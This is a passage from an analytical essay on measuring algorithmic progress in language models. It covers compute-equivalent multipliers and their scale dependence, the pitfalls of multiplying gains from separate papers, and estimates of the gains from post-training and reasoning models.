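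The paper's total of 3,360× seems to hold the newer model's budget fixed, although the paper's definition starts from the older algorithm's budget. With the Transformer's budget fixed, the rounded fits give a gain of about 1,400× for moving from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, close to the paper's combined figure of 1,309× for its two scale-dependent changes. With the LSTM's budget fixed, the gain is about 230×, and the total would be about 600×.

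### Growth of 63% a year, or none

Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of reference model can determine the measured rate of progress. Their example is a hypothetical developer who adopts mixture-of-experts Transformers and never changes the algorithm again, but uses more compute for each later model.

The first reference model is a dense Transformer, which uses all of its parameters for every token. If mixture-of-experts gives a 2× gain over it at every compute budget, every model in the series has a multiplier of 2, and measured progress after the first year is 0%. When the reference model is an LSTM, each new model has a larger multiplier than the last, because it uses more compute and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the multiplier grows by about 63% a year.

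By one estimate, the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the rounded fits give growth of 48% a year with the LSTM's budget fixed and 73% with the Transformer's, even though the developer in the example has discovered nothing new in either case.

This makes old references risky for forecasting. Efficiency could keep growing exponentially relative to LSTMs without next year's algorithm beating this year's. The natural reference for estimating what new research is worth to a developer is the developer's current recipe, trained with the compute the developer plans to use.

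### Choosing a level of performance

Analysts who fix a performance level instead of a budget face the same problem. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance at image classification halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu objected that the halving time depends heavily on the performance level chosen, and used their own fitted formula to estimate it at several levels of accuracy.

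| Accuracy to reach | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The slowest and fastest rates differ more than tenfold, but most of that difference comes from target accuracies above 84%. Under the formula, a classifier with 2012 algorithms and AlexNet's training images levels off at about 86% accuracy, however much compute it gets. As the target approaches that ceiling, the compute an old algorithm needs goes to infinity, so any later algorithm that reaches the target looks far more efficient.

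Hernandez and Brown had also worried about this, and made a rough check at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50. They found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as before. This is consistent with the table, where the pace also changes little between 60% and 80%. The tenfold variation is therefore more a reason for caution about targets near the limit of what old systems could do than a correction to the 16-month figure.

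Their result was more sensitive to when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet made 90 passes through its training images but had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. Had its developers stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30× instead of 44×, with no change to any later classifier.

### A steeper slope is an interaction

If extra compute helps a Transformer more than an LSTM, compute and the algorithm interact. The fitted lines give the loss for each architecture at two levels of compute, so we can calculate the size of that interaction. The table shows the natural logarithm of the reducible loss, where lower is better.

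| | 10^17 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| Transformer | 0.82 | −0.28 |

Going from the small LSTM to the large Transformer lowers this number by 1.34. More compute alone lowers it by 0.79, and the new algorithm alone by 0.24. The remaining 0.31 appears only when both change.

| Part of the gain | Share (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| Compute alone | 59% |
| Algorithm alone | 18% |
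| Interaction | 23% |

The interaction comes entirely from the difference in exponents:

(0.093 − 0.067) × ln(1.3 × 10^22 / 10^17) = 0.31

Gundlach and colleagues claim that compute, rather than time, may explain most algorithmic progress. In this grid, compute's share of the gain depends on which factor is credited with the interaction. An analyst who scales up the LSTM first and then switches to the Transformer credits the interaction to the algorithm, which leaves compute with 59%. An analyst who switches first and then scales up credits it to compute, which raises compute's share to 82%. The Shapley value splits the interaction between the two and gives compute 70%.

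The multipliers also depend on this choice. The Transformer made training 3,600 times as efficient when measured at the large budget, but that figure credits the algorithm with a benefit that required the extra compute. At the small budget, its multiplier is 37, and the rest of the gain looks like a result of scaling. People may therefore agree on all four numbers in the grid and still disagree about whether progress was "mostly compute".

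Logarithms suit this comparison because equal exponents, which produce a constant multiplier, then also produce no interaction. In plain nats, the four losses instead give a split of 74% for compute, 29% for the algorithm and −3% for the interaction. The large LSTM's loss is already lower, which leaves less for the Transformer to remove and almost exactly cancels the effect of the Transformer's steeper slope.

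### How far the experiments reach

All of these figures are extrapolated from very small models. The largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOP by the formula C = 6ND. Since the fits start at 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM's exponent is estimated from roughly one order of magnitude of compute, and the historical reconstruction extends it by another five. Even the 29× gap involves some extrapolation, because by the rounded fit an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the loss at which the gap is measured, several times more than the largest run used.

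Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the exponents by changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. When they held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they instead held the constant *a* fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The second test is less informative because it also changes the predicted losses inside the range they measured.

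The wide range affects the qualitative claim less. On a logarithmic scale, 485× is still 62% of the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated, and the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the reconstructed gain. A 25% change in the gap is about 0.0065, much larger than the reported statistical error of ±0.001 in the LSTM exponent. But that error covers only the curve fitting, and Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from tuning, the dataset and the assumed floor, although varying the floor from 1.6 to 2.2 nats had comparatively little effect on the total.

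They also tested a two-layer LSTM to check whether using a single layer had been a handicap. The two-layer version did worse at every size and improved more slowly with scale, which rules out that explanation. A better recipe for large LSTMs could still exist, and it would shrink the multipliers most at the budgets where they are now largest.

Other studies disagree on whether architecture affects scaling. According to Gundlach and colleagues, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) found that exponents changed little between architectures. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) found that Transformers scaled better than LSTMs on speech.

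Ho and colleagues estimate statistically that the Transformer's gain is only 9.6× at 10^25 FLOP, where the LSTM and Transformer fits imply more than 2,000× whichever budget is fixed. This is weak evidence against a widening gap, because their formula assumes that the Transformer lowers loss by the same percentage at every scale and so could not have detected a steeper slope. Training LSTMs and Transformers at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP would be a much better test.

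### Does mixture-of-experts depend on scale too?

The 0% growth rate against dense Transformers assumes that mixture-of-experts gives a 2× gain at every compute budget. Tillman, writing for Forethought, argues that this gain also grows with compute, so the original analysis may understate how much of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

The best support comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much compute a dense model needs to match a mixture-of-experts model's loss. The team trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, using budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The mixture-of-experts advantage grew with compute for every design tested, and was larger for designs that send each token to a smaller fraction of the experts.

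Tian and colleagues predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP for a design that activates about 3% of its experts at a time. They then trained a similar model, which uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and compared it with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, with about a seventh of the compute.

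That result confirms a large advantage at one scale, well above the range of the original experiments, but the evidence that the advantage grows with compute comes from the smaller runs. For the design with a predicted gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP, the formula fitted to those runs implies a gain of about 4.5× at 10^20. Each tenfold increase in compute thus raises the gain by about a quarter, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of nearly two or more.

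If this is right, the imaginary developer's models would improve by about 15% a year against dense Transformers, assuming compute grows 4.1-fold a year. The size of the effect is still uncertain. Tillman also cites *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski and colleagues, 2024) for a gain of 20× at 10^20 FLOP, more than four times what Tian and colleagues' formula gives at the same budget. Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of scaling up mixture-of-experts may be scale-dependent, but these fall outside their study period, which ends in 2023.

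### What the earlier estimates measured

Byrnes thinks the widely quoted estimate that required compute halves every eight months is mostly an artifact of this kind. Suppose Transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets. If developers adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only added compute, an analyst comparing their models with LSTMs would still find a further tenfold efficiency gain by 2025, or about 39% a year, even though the algorithm had not changed.

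A reader replied that Ho and colleagues' method might avoid this mistake because their data include many models from after 2018. If the later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a statistical fit should show no progress. The reader conceded that the correlation between compute and date makes the results very noisy.

Byrnes answered that the researchers' result is easy to misunderstand, and that he was not accusing them of an error. The reader's argument would be stronger if the formula had a separate exponent for Transformers, but the preferred version uses the same exponents for every design, so it fits LSTMs and Transformers with a compromise slope.

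Suppose the true exponent for Transformers is 0.093 but the shared exponent is estimated at 0.080. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, Transformers will improve faster than the formula predicts from compute alone. Mistakenly attributing the excess to the date gives efficiency growth of 26% a year. The actual size of the error depends on how many small models from later years are in the data, since enough of them would reveal it.

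In another exchange under Byrnes's essay, a reader listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including the Muon optimizer and newer forms of attention. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these techniques matter but came after the period that the paper and the 22,000× estimate both cover. Byrnes now guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the switch to Chinchilla's rule, add up to less than 10×.

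Anson Ho, whose own estimate is in question, largely accepts the argument. In his essay for Epoch AI, he writes that almost all existing estimates were misleading because they ignored scale dependence and better data. He had already found the fast rates hard to reconcile with the models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient, but their algorithms don't look different enough to explain that.

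Ho still hesitates to rely on one paper that extrapolates so far. He notes that scale dependence might itself depend on scale, and then a slope measured on tiny models would be weak evidence about large ones. He also wants experiments that cover data and post-training. The figures he quotes, including a gain of more than 20,000× at 10^23 FLOP, come from an earlier version of the paper, but his objections also apply to the latest one.

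### Progress with compute held constant

Tillman used the earlier version to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved if compute had stopped growing. From 2017 to 2025, with actual compute budgets, the efficiency gain was 21,400×, a doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it was 155×, a doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155× gain still came from replacing the LSTM, so a later starting date would have left very little gain.

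This matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. Tillman discusses one that would limit runs to 10^24 FLOP and restrict algorithmic research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability is estimated to fall threefold a year. If much of that decline appeared only because budgets kept growing, a cap would lose its effect more slowly than the estimate implies, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

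A policy that lets compute grow while trying to slow algorithmic research faces the opposite problem, because scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as budgets rise. With enough compute, even a crude version of such an improvement beats a well-tuned older method. Tillman therefore doubts that researchers could have missed the Transformer for long while compute kept growing.

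## Why compute multipliers cannot simply be multiplied together

Forecasters often want the total gain from many improvements, but most papers measure only one. The usual shortcut is to multiply together the compute multipliers from separate papers. If one paper reports that a new optimizer doubles efficiency and another reports that a new architecture triples it, the shortcut gives a total of 6×. Some people add orders of magnitude instead, which is the same calculation in logarithms.

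Multiplying gains together quickly produces large totals. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes discusses Amodei's remark that AI companies occasionally find a multiplier of about 10. Three such finds would multiply to 1,000×, before counting any smaller ones. Errors compound too. If ten methods each give a true gain of 1.2× but the papers report 1.3×, multiplying the reported gains gives about 14× instead of about 6×.

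Multiplying is harmless when the total is already known. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 spent on GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this drop might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the software to the hardware and 8× from better data. He chose these factors so that they multiply to 600. They show one way to divide the total, and a larger factor for data would require a smaller one elsewhere.

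### The rule for combining two gains

Building an unknown total from separate gains is harder. Let f be the CEG function from algorithm 1 to algorithm 2, and g the function from algorithm 2 to algorithm 3. The definition that Gundlach and colleagues use gives the total in three steps:

1. Algorithm 1 with compute C performs as well as algorithm 2 with compute C/f(C).
2. Call this smaller amount C′. Algorithm 2 with compute C′ performs as well as algorithm 3 with compute C′/g(C′).
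3. Algorithm 3 therefore matches algorithm 1 with compute C/(f(C) × g(C′)).

The total multiplier at compute C is

h(C) = f(C) × g(C/f(C))

The second gain applies at a lower budget than the first, because the first improvement has already reduced the compute needed.

Suppose the first improvement has a multiplier f of 10 at every budget, and the second has a multiplier g(C) = (C/10^20)^0.25. The second improvement gives no gain at 10^20 FLOP, and its multiplier grows 1.8-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. At C = 10^24 FLOP, f(C) × g(C) = 10 × 10 = 100. But algorithm 2 needs only 10^23 FLOP to match algorithm 1 at 10^24 FLOP, and g is 5.6 at that smaller budget, so the correct total is 10 × 5.6 = 56.

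That answer holds the oldest algorithm's compute fixed. If a developer instead uses 10^24 FLOP with algorithm 3, matching the result would take 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP with algorithm 2 or 2.2 × 10^26 with algorithm 1, a total multiplier of about 215×. The simple product, 100×, is too high for the first comparison and too low for the second.

If g is constant, the budget doesn't matter. The simple product is then correct, provided that the second paper used algorithm 2 as its baseline, so that it measured its gain on top of the first one, and that both papers used the same measure of performance. If one change doubles efficiency as measured by loss and another triples it on a coding test, their product of 6× applies to neither measure.

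### Methods that remove the same waste

Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, some of which do not improve the model. Method A avoids 50 of these wasted units, so its multiplier is 2. Method B avoids 40, so its multiplier is 1.67. The product is 3.3, but the multiplier from using both methods depends on how many of the same wasted units they avoid.

| Waste that both methods would avoid | Compute still needed with both | Joint multiplier |
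|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 50 units | 2.0 |
| 20 units | 30 units | 3.3 |
| None | 10 units | 10.0 |

In the first row, B saves nothing beyond what A already saves, so multiplying counts the same saving twice. The product is correct only in the middle row, where B saves 40% of whatever compute remains after A. When the savings don't overlap at all, the combined multiplier is larger than the product.

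Researchers who have tested for overlap have often found it. The newer Transformer components gave a combined multiplier of 1.33× instead of the predicted 3.55×, and newer data and recipes gave about 15× instead of 44×. But Josephson's team found almost no overlap among the three components it added to nanoGPT, so there is no standard discount for overlap.

The choice of baseline can also cause double counting. Gundlach and colleagues note that the optimizer Adam makes Transformers more efficient, while most of the best LSTMs used older optimizers. Multiplying the gain from switching an LSTM to a Transformer by the gain from switching the Transformer to Adam works only if the first comparison trained its Transformer with the older optimizer. If that Transformer already used Adam, the first multiplier includes Adam's benefit, and multiplying by the second counts it twice.

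### Multipliers measured at different scales

The table gives invented multipliers for a text filter that helps small models and an architecture that helps large ones.

| | 10^18 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 3 | 1 |
| New architecture | 1 | 3 |

If each paper reports its method at the scale where that method works best, multiplying the two reported multipliers gives 9×, but using both methods together gives only about 3× at either scale.

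Some published multipliers shrink with scale and others grow. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of the best new optimizers over AdamW shrank as models grew, while in other experiments the advantage of mixture-of-experts grew with compute. Multiplying the optimizer figure from the smallest models by the mixture-of-experts figure from the largest runs would overstate the combined gain at every scale.

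Most published experiments are small, so methods whose benefits fade with scale are probably overrepresented when published multipliers are multiplied together. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

### Rival methods with the same baseline

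A developer normally trains a given set of parameters with one optimizer at a time, so having three optimizers that are each 1.4 times as fast as AdamW gives a speedup of 1.4×, not the 2.7× from multiplying all three. Combining their ideas might give a larger speedup, although the fastest ones already share the idea of adjusting whole matrices of parameters.

The same mistake is easy to make with successive versions of a method. Suppose version 2 is twice as efficient as version 1, and version 3 is three times as efficient as version 1. Version 3 is then only 1.5 times as efficient as version 2, and the total gain is 3×. Multiplying 2 by 3 counts the first improvement twice.

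Some improvements recover a loss caused by an earlier change. Byrnes cites multi-query attention, which made it practical for models to read longer texts but reduced performance at any given length. Later designs recovered most of the loss while still saving memory. If the first change had a multiplier of 0.8 and the second 1.2, the two together would give 0.96, but an analyst who collected only reported improvements would find a gain of 1.2×.

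Byrnes suspects a similar error in Amodei's 2025 guess that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company triples its number of chips. The chips spend more time waiting for data from each other, so training uses only 40% of their peak speed, down from 60%. Engineers then restore the figure to 60%, a gain of 1.5×. The company can now do three times as much arithmetic as before, but multiplying the growth in chips by the engineers' gain gives 4.5×, because it leaves out the earlier drop from 60% to 40%.

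Counting the FLOP that training actually performs avoids this error. Such gains are also limited, because chips can't exceed 100% of their peak speed. A reader of the essay listed the percentages of peak speed that large training systems reached, which ranged from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024, with no steady rise. It is unclear whether Amodei counted this way, and Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, says he is still confused about what the fourfold figure covers.

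### A published product of 76×

Gundlach and colleagues themselves take the shortcut of multiplying gains together in one calculation. They measured a 7.9× gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer at small scale, then multiplied it by estimates from other papers of about 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers, to get 75.8×.

The calculation doesn't meet the conditions for multiplying. None of the other papers used the modern Transformer from these experiments as its baseline. The compute budgets don't match either. The 7.9× applies to Transformers trained with about 10^15 FLOP. If mixture-of-experts halved the compute needed, the gain from better data would have to be measured at 5 × 10^14 FLOP, but the 3× comes from runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, at least 200,000 times as large. The performance measures also differ, because loss is not comparable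 between datasets and the data estimate relies on test results.

The individual estimates are uncertain too:

- **Tokenizers.** The 1.6× comes from a study in which an inefficient tokenizer raised training costs by up to 68%. Byrnes thinks that figure describes a tokenizer built for English and used on many languages, which few developers would do. He cites a comparison in which nanochat's tokenizer compressed text 0% to 15% better than GPT-2's.
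- **Data.** Most older web datasets in the study behind the 3× were within that factor of one another, but the study claims a gain of 10× for its own best dataset.
- **Mixture-of-experts.** If the gain grows with compute, as Forethought argues, 2× may be too high for such small models.

These problems matter less because Gundlach and colleagues wanted to show that improvements at small scale fall far short of the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated. Their product of 76× is about 290 times smaller than that estimate. Leaving out tokenizers lowers the 76× to 47×, while using 10× for data instead of 3× raises it to about 250×, which is still almost 90 times smaller. The conclusion therefore holds even though 76× is a poor estimate of the total gain.

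Their main reconstruction, which reaches a total of 3,360×, handles interactions more carefully. It leaves out data and tokenizers because the estimates are so uncertain. The separate gains from the newer Transformer components multiply to 3.55×, but their joint gain is 1.33×, so the reconstruction raises each component's multiplier to the power of 0.225 (3.55^0.225 = 1.33). This reduces the gain from normalizing before each block from 1.87× to 1.15×, for example, and the gain from rotary encodings from 1.44× to 1.09×.

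This makes the components consistent with their measured joint gain, but the equal proportions are a convention, because the experiment doesn't show which components overlap. Mixture-of-experts is still counted at its full 2×, with no test of how it interacts with the rest. The total also depends on how the joint gain is measured. Using the 2.7× from individual training curves instead of the 1.33× from scaling fits would double it to about 6,800×.

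The reconstruction also seems to mix budgets. Its 3.7× gain from abandoning Kaplan's rule applies to a developer who spends 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP under that rule, but its total appears to be based on the newer model having that same budget. Matching the newer model under Kaplan's rule would take about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, so the gain would be about 7×. Correcting this would leave the total unchanged but reduce the LSTM-to-Transformer gain from 352× to about 180×.

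### How long a gain lasts

Even a correct chain of gains can mislead a forecaster if the early gains stop mattering. In an online discussion of AI forecasting, one participant compared algorithmic progress to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. Multiplying the three gains gives 1,000×, but if the three harvests started out equal, the farm grows only ten times as much fruit as before.

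On this view, gains from cheaper computing accumulate for many years because every later training run benefits, but many algorithmic gains last only a few years. Carefully selecting training text may stop helping once models are large enough to need more text, and data aimed at one benchmark loses its value when developers switch to harder tests.

Another participant accepted the principle but doubted that it mattered much in practice, because major improvements, such as Transformers over LSTMs and Chinchilla's rule over Kaplan's, still hold at larger scales. The first participant replied that the lasting improvements to the Transformer itself are modest. An experiment that trained the GPT-3 and Llama 2 versions of the Transformer on the same text suggested a total gain of about 5× in the six years after the Transformer's introduction, or about 31% a year. This is far below the estimates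 of 3× or 4× a year, although it excludes gains from mixture-of-experts.

Of three comparisons in Ho and colleagues' paper, two showed efficiency growing about fourfold a year, but one of those covered little more than a year. These comparisons are evidence that gains can accumulate quickly over short periods, but weaker evidence about whether a gain from 2014 still helps a model in 2025.

The two participants were partly discussing different improvements. The evidence on data filtering supports the first participant, at least when text is scarce, while the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers support the second. Researchers could test whether an old improvement still helps by removing it from a current recipe, retraining at a current budget and measuring the loss on current tests. If the model does just as well without the improvement, that improvement's multiplier should no longer be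 included in the product.

### When multiplying gives too little

Multiplying can also understate the combined gain when methods remove separate sources of waste, as in the last row of the earlier table, or when one change makes another possible.

Suppose an old recipe becomes unstable in runs larger than 10^22 FLOP. A fix makes training stable at any scale but saves only 5% of the compute in smaller runs, so a small experiment gives it a multiplier of about 1.05. A new architecture has a multiplier of 1.2 in small runs and 4 at 10^24 FLOP, but it cannot train at that scale without the fix. Multiplying the two small-run estimates gives an estimated joint gain of 1.26×.

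For a developer with 10^24 FLOP, the gain is far larger. With the old recipe, this developer does best by stopping at 10^22 FLOP and leaving the other 99% of the budget unused. The fixed recipe needs about 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP to match that result, so its multiplier at a budget of 10^24 is about 105. If the developer spends the full 10^24 FLOP on the fixed recipe, the old recipe can't match the result at any budget, so the multiplier is undefined. The architecture's fourfold gain at that scale also requires the fix.

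*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes larger runs as the main benefit of newer recipes. Its version of the GPT-3 recipe was unstable on one of the datasets, even at the small scale tested. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules, which save little compute but make training more reliable. They add that methods for splitting a model across many chips make large runs feasible without necessarily reducing the FLOP needed. Multiplying efficiency gains together can therefore overstate the combined gain from the components included and still miss much of what made larger models possible.

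### What a paper should report

Multipliers would be easier to combine if papers reported performance curves for both the old and the new method at several budgets. Readers could then find the multiplier at the budget that results from earlier improvements, holding either model's compute fixed. The comparison by Wen and colleagues comes close, covering four model sizes and one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text.

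A paper also needs to list which recent improvements its baseline already includes. Ideally, the researchers would train models with the new method, with the existing improvement most likely to overlap with it, with both, and with neither. For a new optimizer, that might mean testing the old and new optimizers on both an old and a new architecture. Four runs at one compute budget would show how the two changes interact at that budget, and repeating the runs at other budgets would show whether the interaction changes with scale.

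All comparisons should use the same text for measuring loss and the same set of tests, since a method may improve one more than the other. The paper should also report the largest run each recipe completed without becoming unstable. Where analysts can afford to train the complete old and new recipes, they should measure the total gain directly and use the separate multipliers only to divide it among the individual changes.

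## Attributing gains to post-training

Post-training is the hardest of the four inputs to separate from the others. It starts from a pretrained base model, so its contribution always depends on the other inputs. Loss on general text is a poor measure of it, because post-training teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions rather than to predict web pages. Analysts have to use benchmarks instead, and the gain varies greatly between them. Post-training also uses compute, both during training and, for reasoning models, each time the model answers. Developers publish little about how much compute they use for either. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, says that there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend, and that existing estimates of software progress don't fully capture post-training.

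### Converting a score into pretraining compute

The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which here means the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as post-training does. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated it for techniques that other researchers had published. They ran no experiments, so they estimated the extra compute in one of two ways.

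The simpler way to estimate a technique's multiplier is to find a small model that, with the technique, beats a larger model without it. In one study, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the best. This system outscored a 175-billion-parameter version that answered without a verifier. The larger model used about 26 times as much training compute, so the verifier's multiplier was at least 26.

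The other way is to fit a line to the scores of models without the technique. If ten times the compute adds s points and the technique adds d points, then

multiplier = 10^(d/s)

For example, a later study improved a verifier by having people check every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which added 8 points. A model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, so each tenfold increase in compute was worth about 8.7 points. The 8-point gain from the better verifier was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by about 8.

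| Technique | Multiplier | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Chain of thought, which prompts a model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 in mathematics and factual knowledge, no clear gain in translation | 0.1% | 1× |
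| InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human examples and ratings | over 3,900 in following instructions, no gain on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | 1× |

Most of the techniques had multipliers above 5, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of pretraining. Davidson and colleagues put little confidence in the individual figures. InstructGPT's multiplier of 3,900 is the product of 30 for fine-tuning on examples and 130 for reinforcement learning. It is also based on human ratings, which the reinforcement learning was designed to improve.

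The estimated gain from chain of thought depends heavily on the baseline. The original estimate used Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. This made extra pretraining look less useful than it was and inflated the multiplier. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models and less mathematical tasks, they got multipliers of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks.

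### The tenfold estimate for reasoning models

Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, applied the method to OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. They assumed that its base model was GPT-4o and estimated the multiplier in three steps:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models.
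2. Find the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score.
3. Divide that by GPT-4o's training compute.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the multiplier was about 9. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two mathematics benchmarks and with other OpenAI reasoning models. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

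The pairings of base models with reasoning models are partly guesswork. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3, for instance, may have been built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Some base models have also already had reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 was trained partly on the outputs of an early version of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek later built on V3, so comparing the two would miss part of the gain.

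The fitted curve is also biased, because newer GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute. The curve therefore overstates the effect of extra pretraining, which may make the multiplier for reasoning too low.

The most important caveat is that the tenfold multiplier includes the pretraining compute saved but not the extra cost of each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without "extended thinking", its mode for longer reasoning. Turning that mode on increases its output another 10 to 20 times, to 20 to 60 times its predecessor's. By contrast, using ten times the pretraining compute, split equally between model size and text, would produce a model about 3.2 times as large, with a cost per token about 3.2 times as high. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues more generally that much recent benchmark progress was possible only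 with models that cost more to run.

Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. On a logarithmic scale, splitting a tenfold gain evenly gives each a multiplier of about 3.2. But they had only three of the four combinations needed to measure the interaction: the old model, the new model without extended thinking and the new model with it. Nobody tested the old model with a comparable amount of thinking, so they count any interaction between training and thinking as part of the gain from thinking.

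That missing combination could matter, because extra compute at the time of use can help models without reasoning training. Davidson and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a programming system that generates many candidate solutions and submits a few. With a million candidates per problem, its 300-million-parameter model beat a 9-billion-parameter model that generated a thousand, even though the larger model had used about 100 times as much training compute.

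### When no amount of pretraining is enough

A large multiplier can mean that post-training helped a lot or that extra pretraining would have helped very little. Suppose post-training adds 20 points on each of four benchmarks. The multiplier will be largest on the benchmark where extra pretraining helps least.

| Points gained from ten times the pretraining compute | Multiplier for a 20-point gain |
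|---|---|
| 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 100,000 |
| 0 | undefined |

Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text, shows the same pattern in real data. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning had a multiplier of 5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1,700 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Adding majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits the most common answer, raised these estimates to 6 and 1.2 million.

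Davidson and colleagues call some of these figures implausibly high. The smallest Minerva model had 8 billion parameters and was pretrained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Multiplying that by 1.2 million gives 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 90 times the largest pretraining runs that Mohri and colleagues cite. Ho and Berg warn that a very large multiplier may describe a "purely fictional hypothetical", because there isn't enough text for such a run.

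The method can even give a large improvement a multiplier below 1. On the Aqua mathematics benchmark, a model with 175 billion parameters scored lower than one with 52 billion, so the fitted line sloped downwards and a higher score corresponded to less compute. Chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but its multiplier was 0.05, which Davidson and colleagues call meaningless.

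In other cases no multiplier exists. If a task requires running code or browsing the web, a language model without the necessary software scores zero at any size. A fitted curve can hide this problem, because a rising straight line eventually reaches every score, and an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100% reaches every score below that. Either would give a multiplier for a score of 65% even if base models could never get past 60%.

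In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists reinforcement learning among changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. A reader replied that it is quantifiable, because a much smaller model with post-training can match a larger base model. The reader is right about benchmarks on which base models keep improving with scale, but on some benchmarks they level off below the post-trained model's score, so no larger base model matches it and Byrnes's view holds.

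Even without a multiplier, the Shapley value can divide the gain in points among the inputs. Researchers can also compare a new form of post-training with an older one rather than with none. Davidson and colleagues suggest this for agents, systems in which software lets a model take actions, because two agent designs can attempt the same tasks.

### The same reinforcement learning on different base models

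If post-training helps strong base models more than weak ones, its multiplier may grow with pretraining compute, as the Transformer's did. Forethought expects this for reinforcement learning, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. But Forethought knows of no study that measures how the multiplier changes with compute.

The most complete experiment uses chess. The researchers behind *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on worked examples, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning and fitted

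score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of it. The function f gives the score when C_RL equals C_ref, and g gives the points gained from each tenfold increase in C_RL.

g rose with the amount of pretraining text and, more weakly, with model size. It would have been constant if the two inputs did not interact on this scale. A check on versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, found the same pattern. Versions with longer pretraining scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it.

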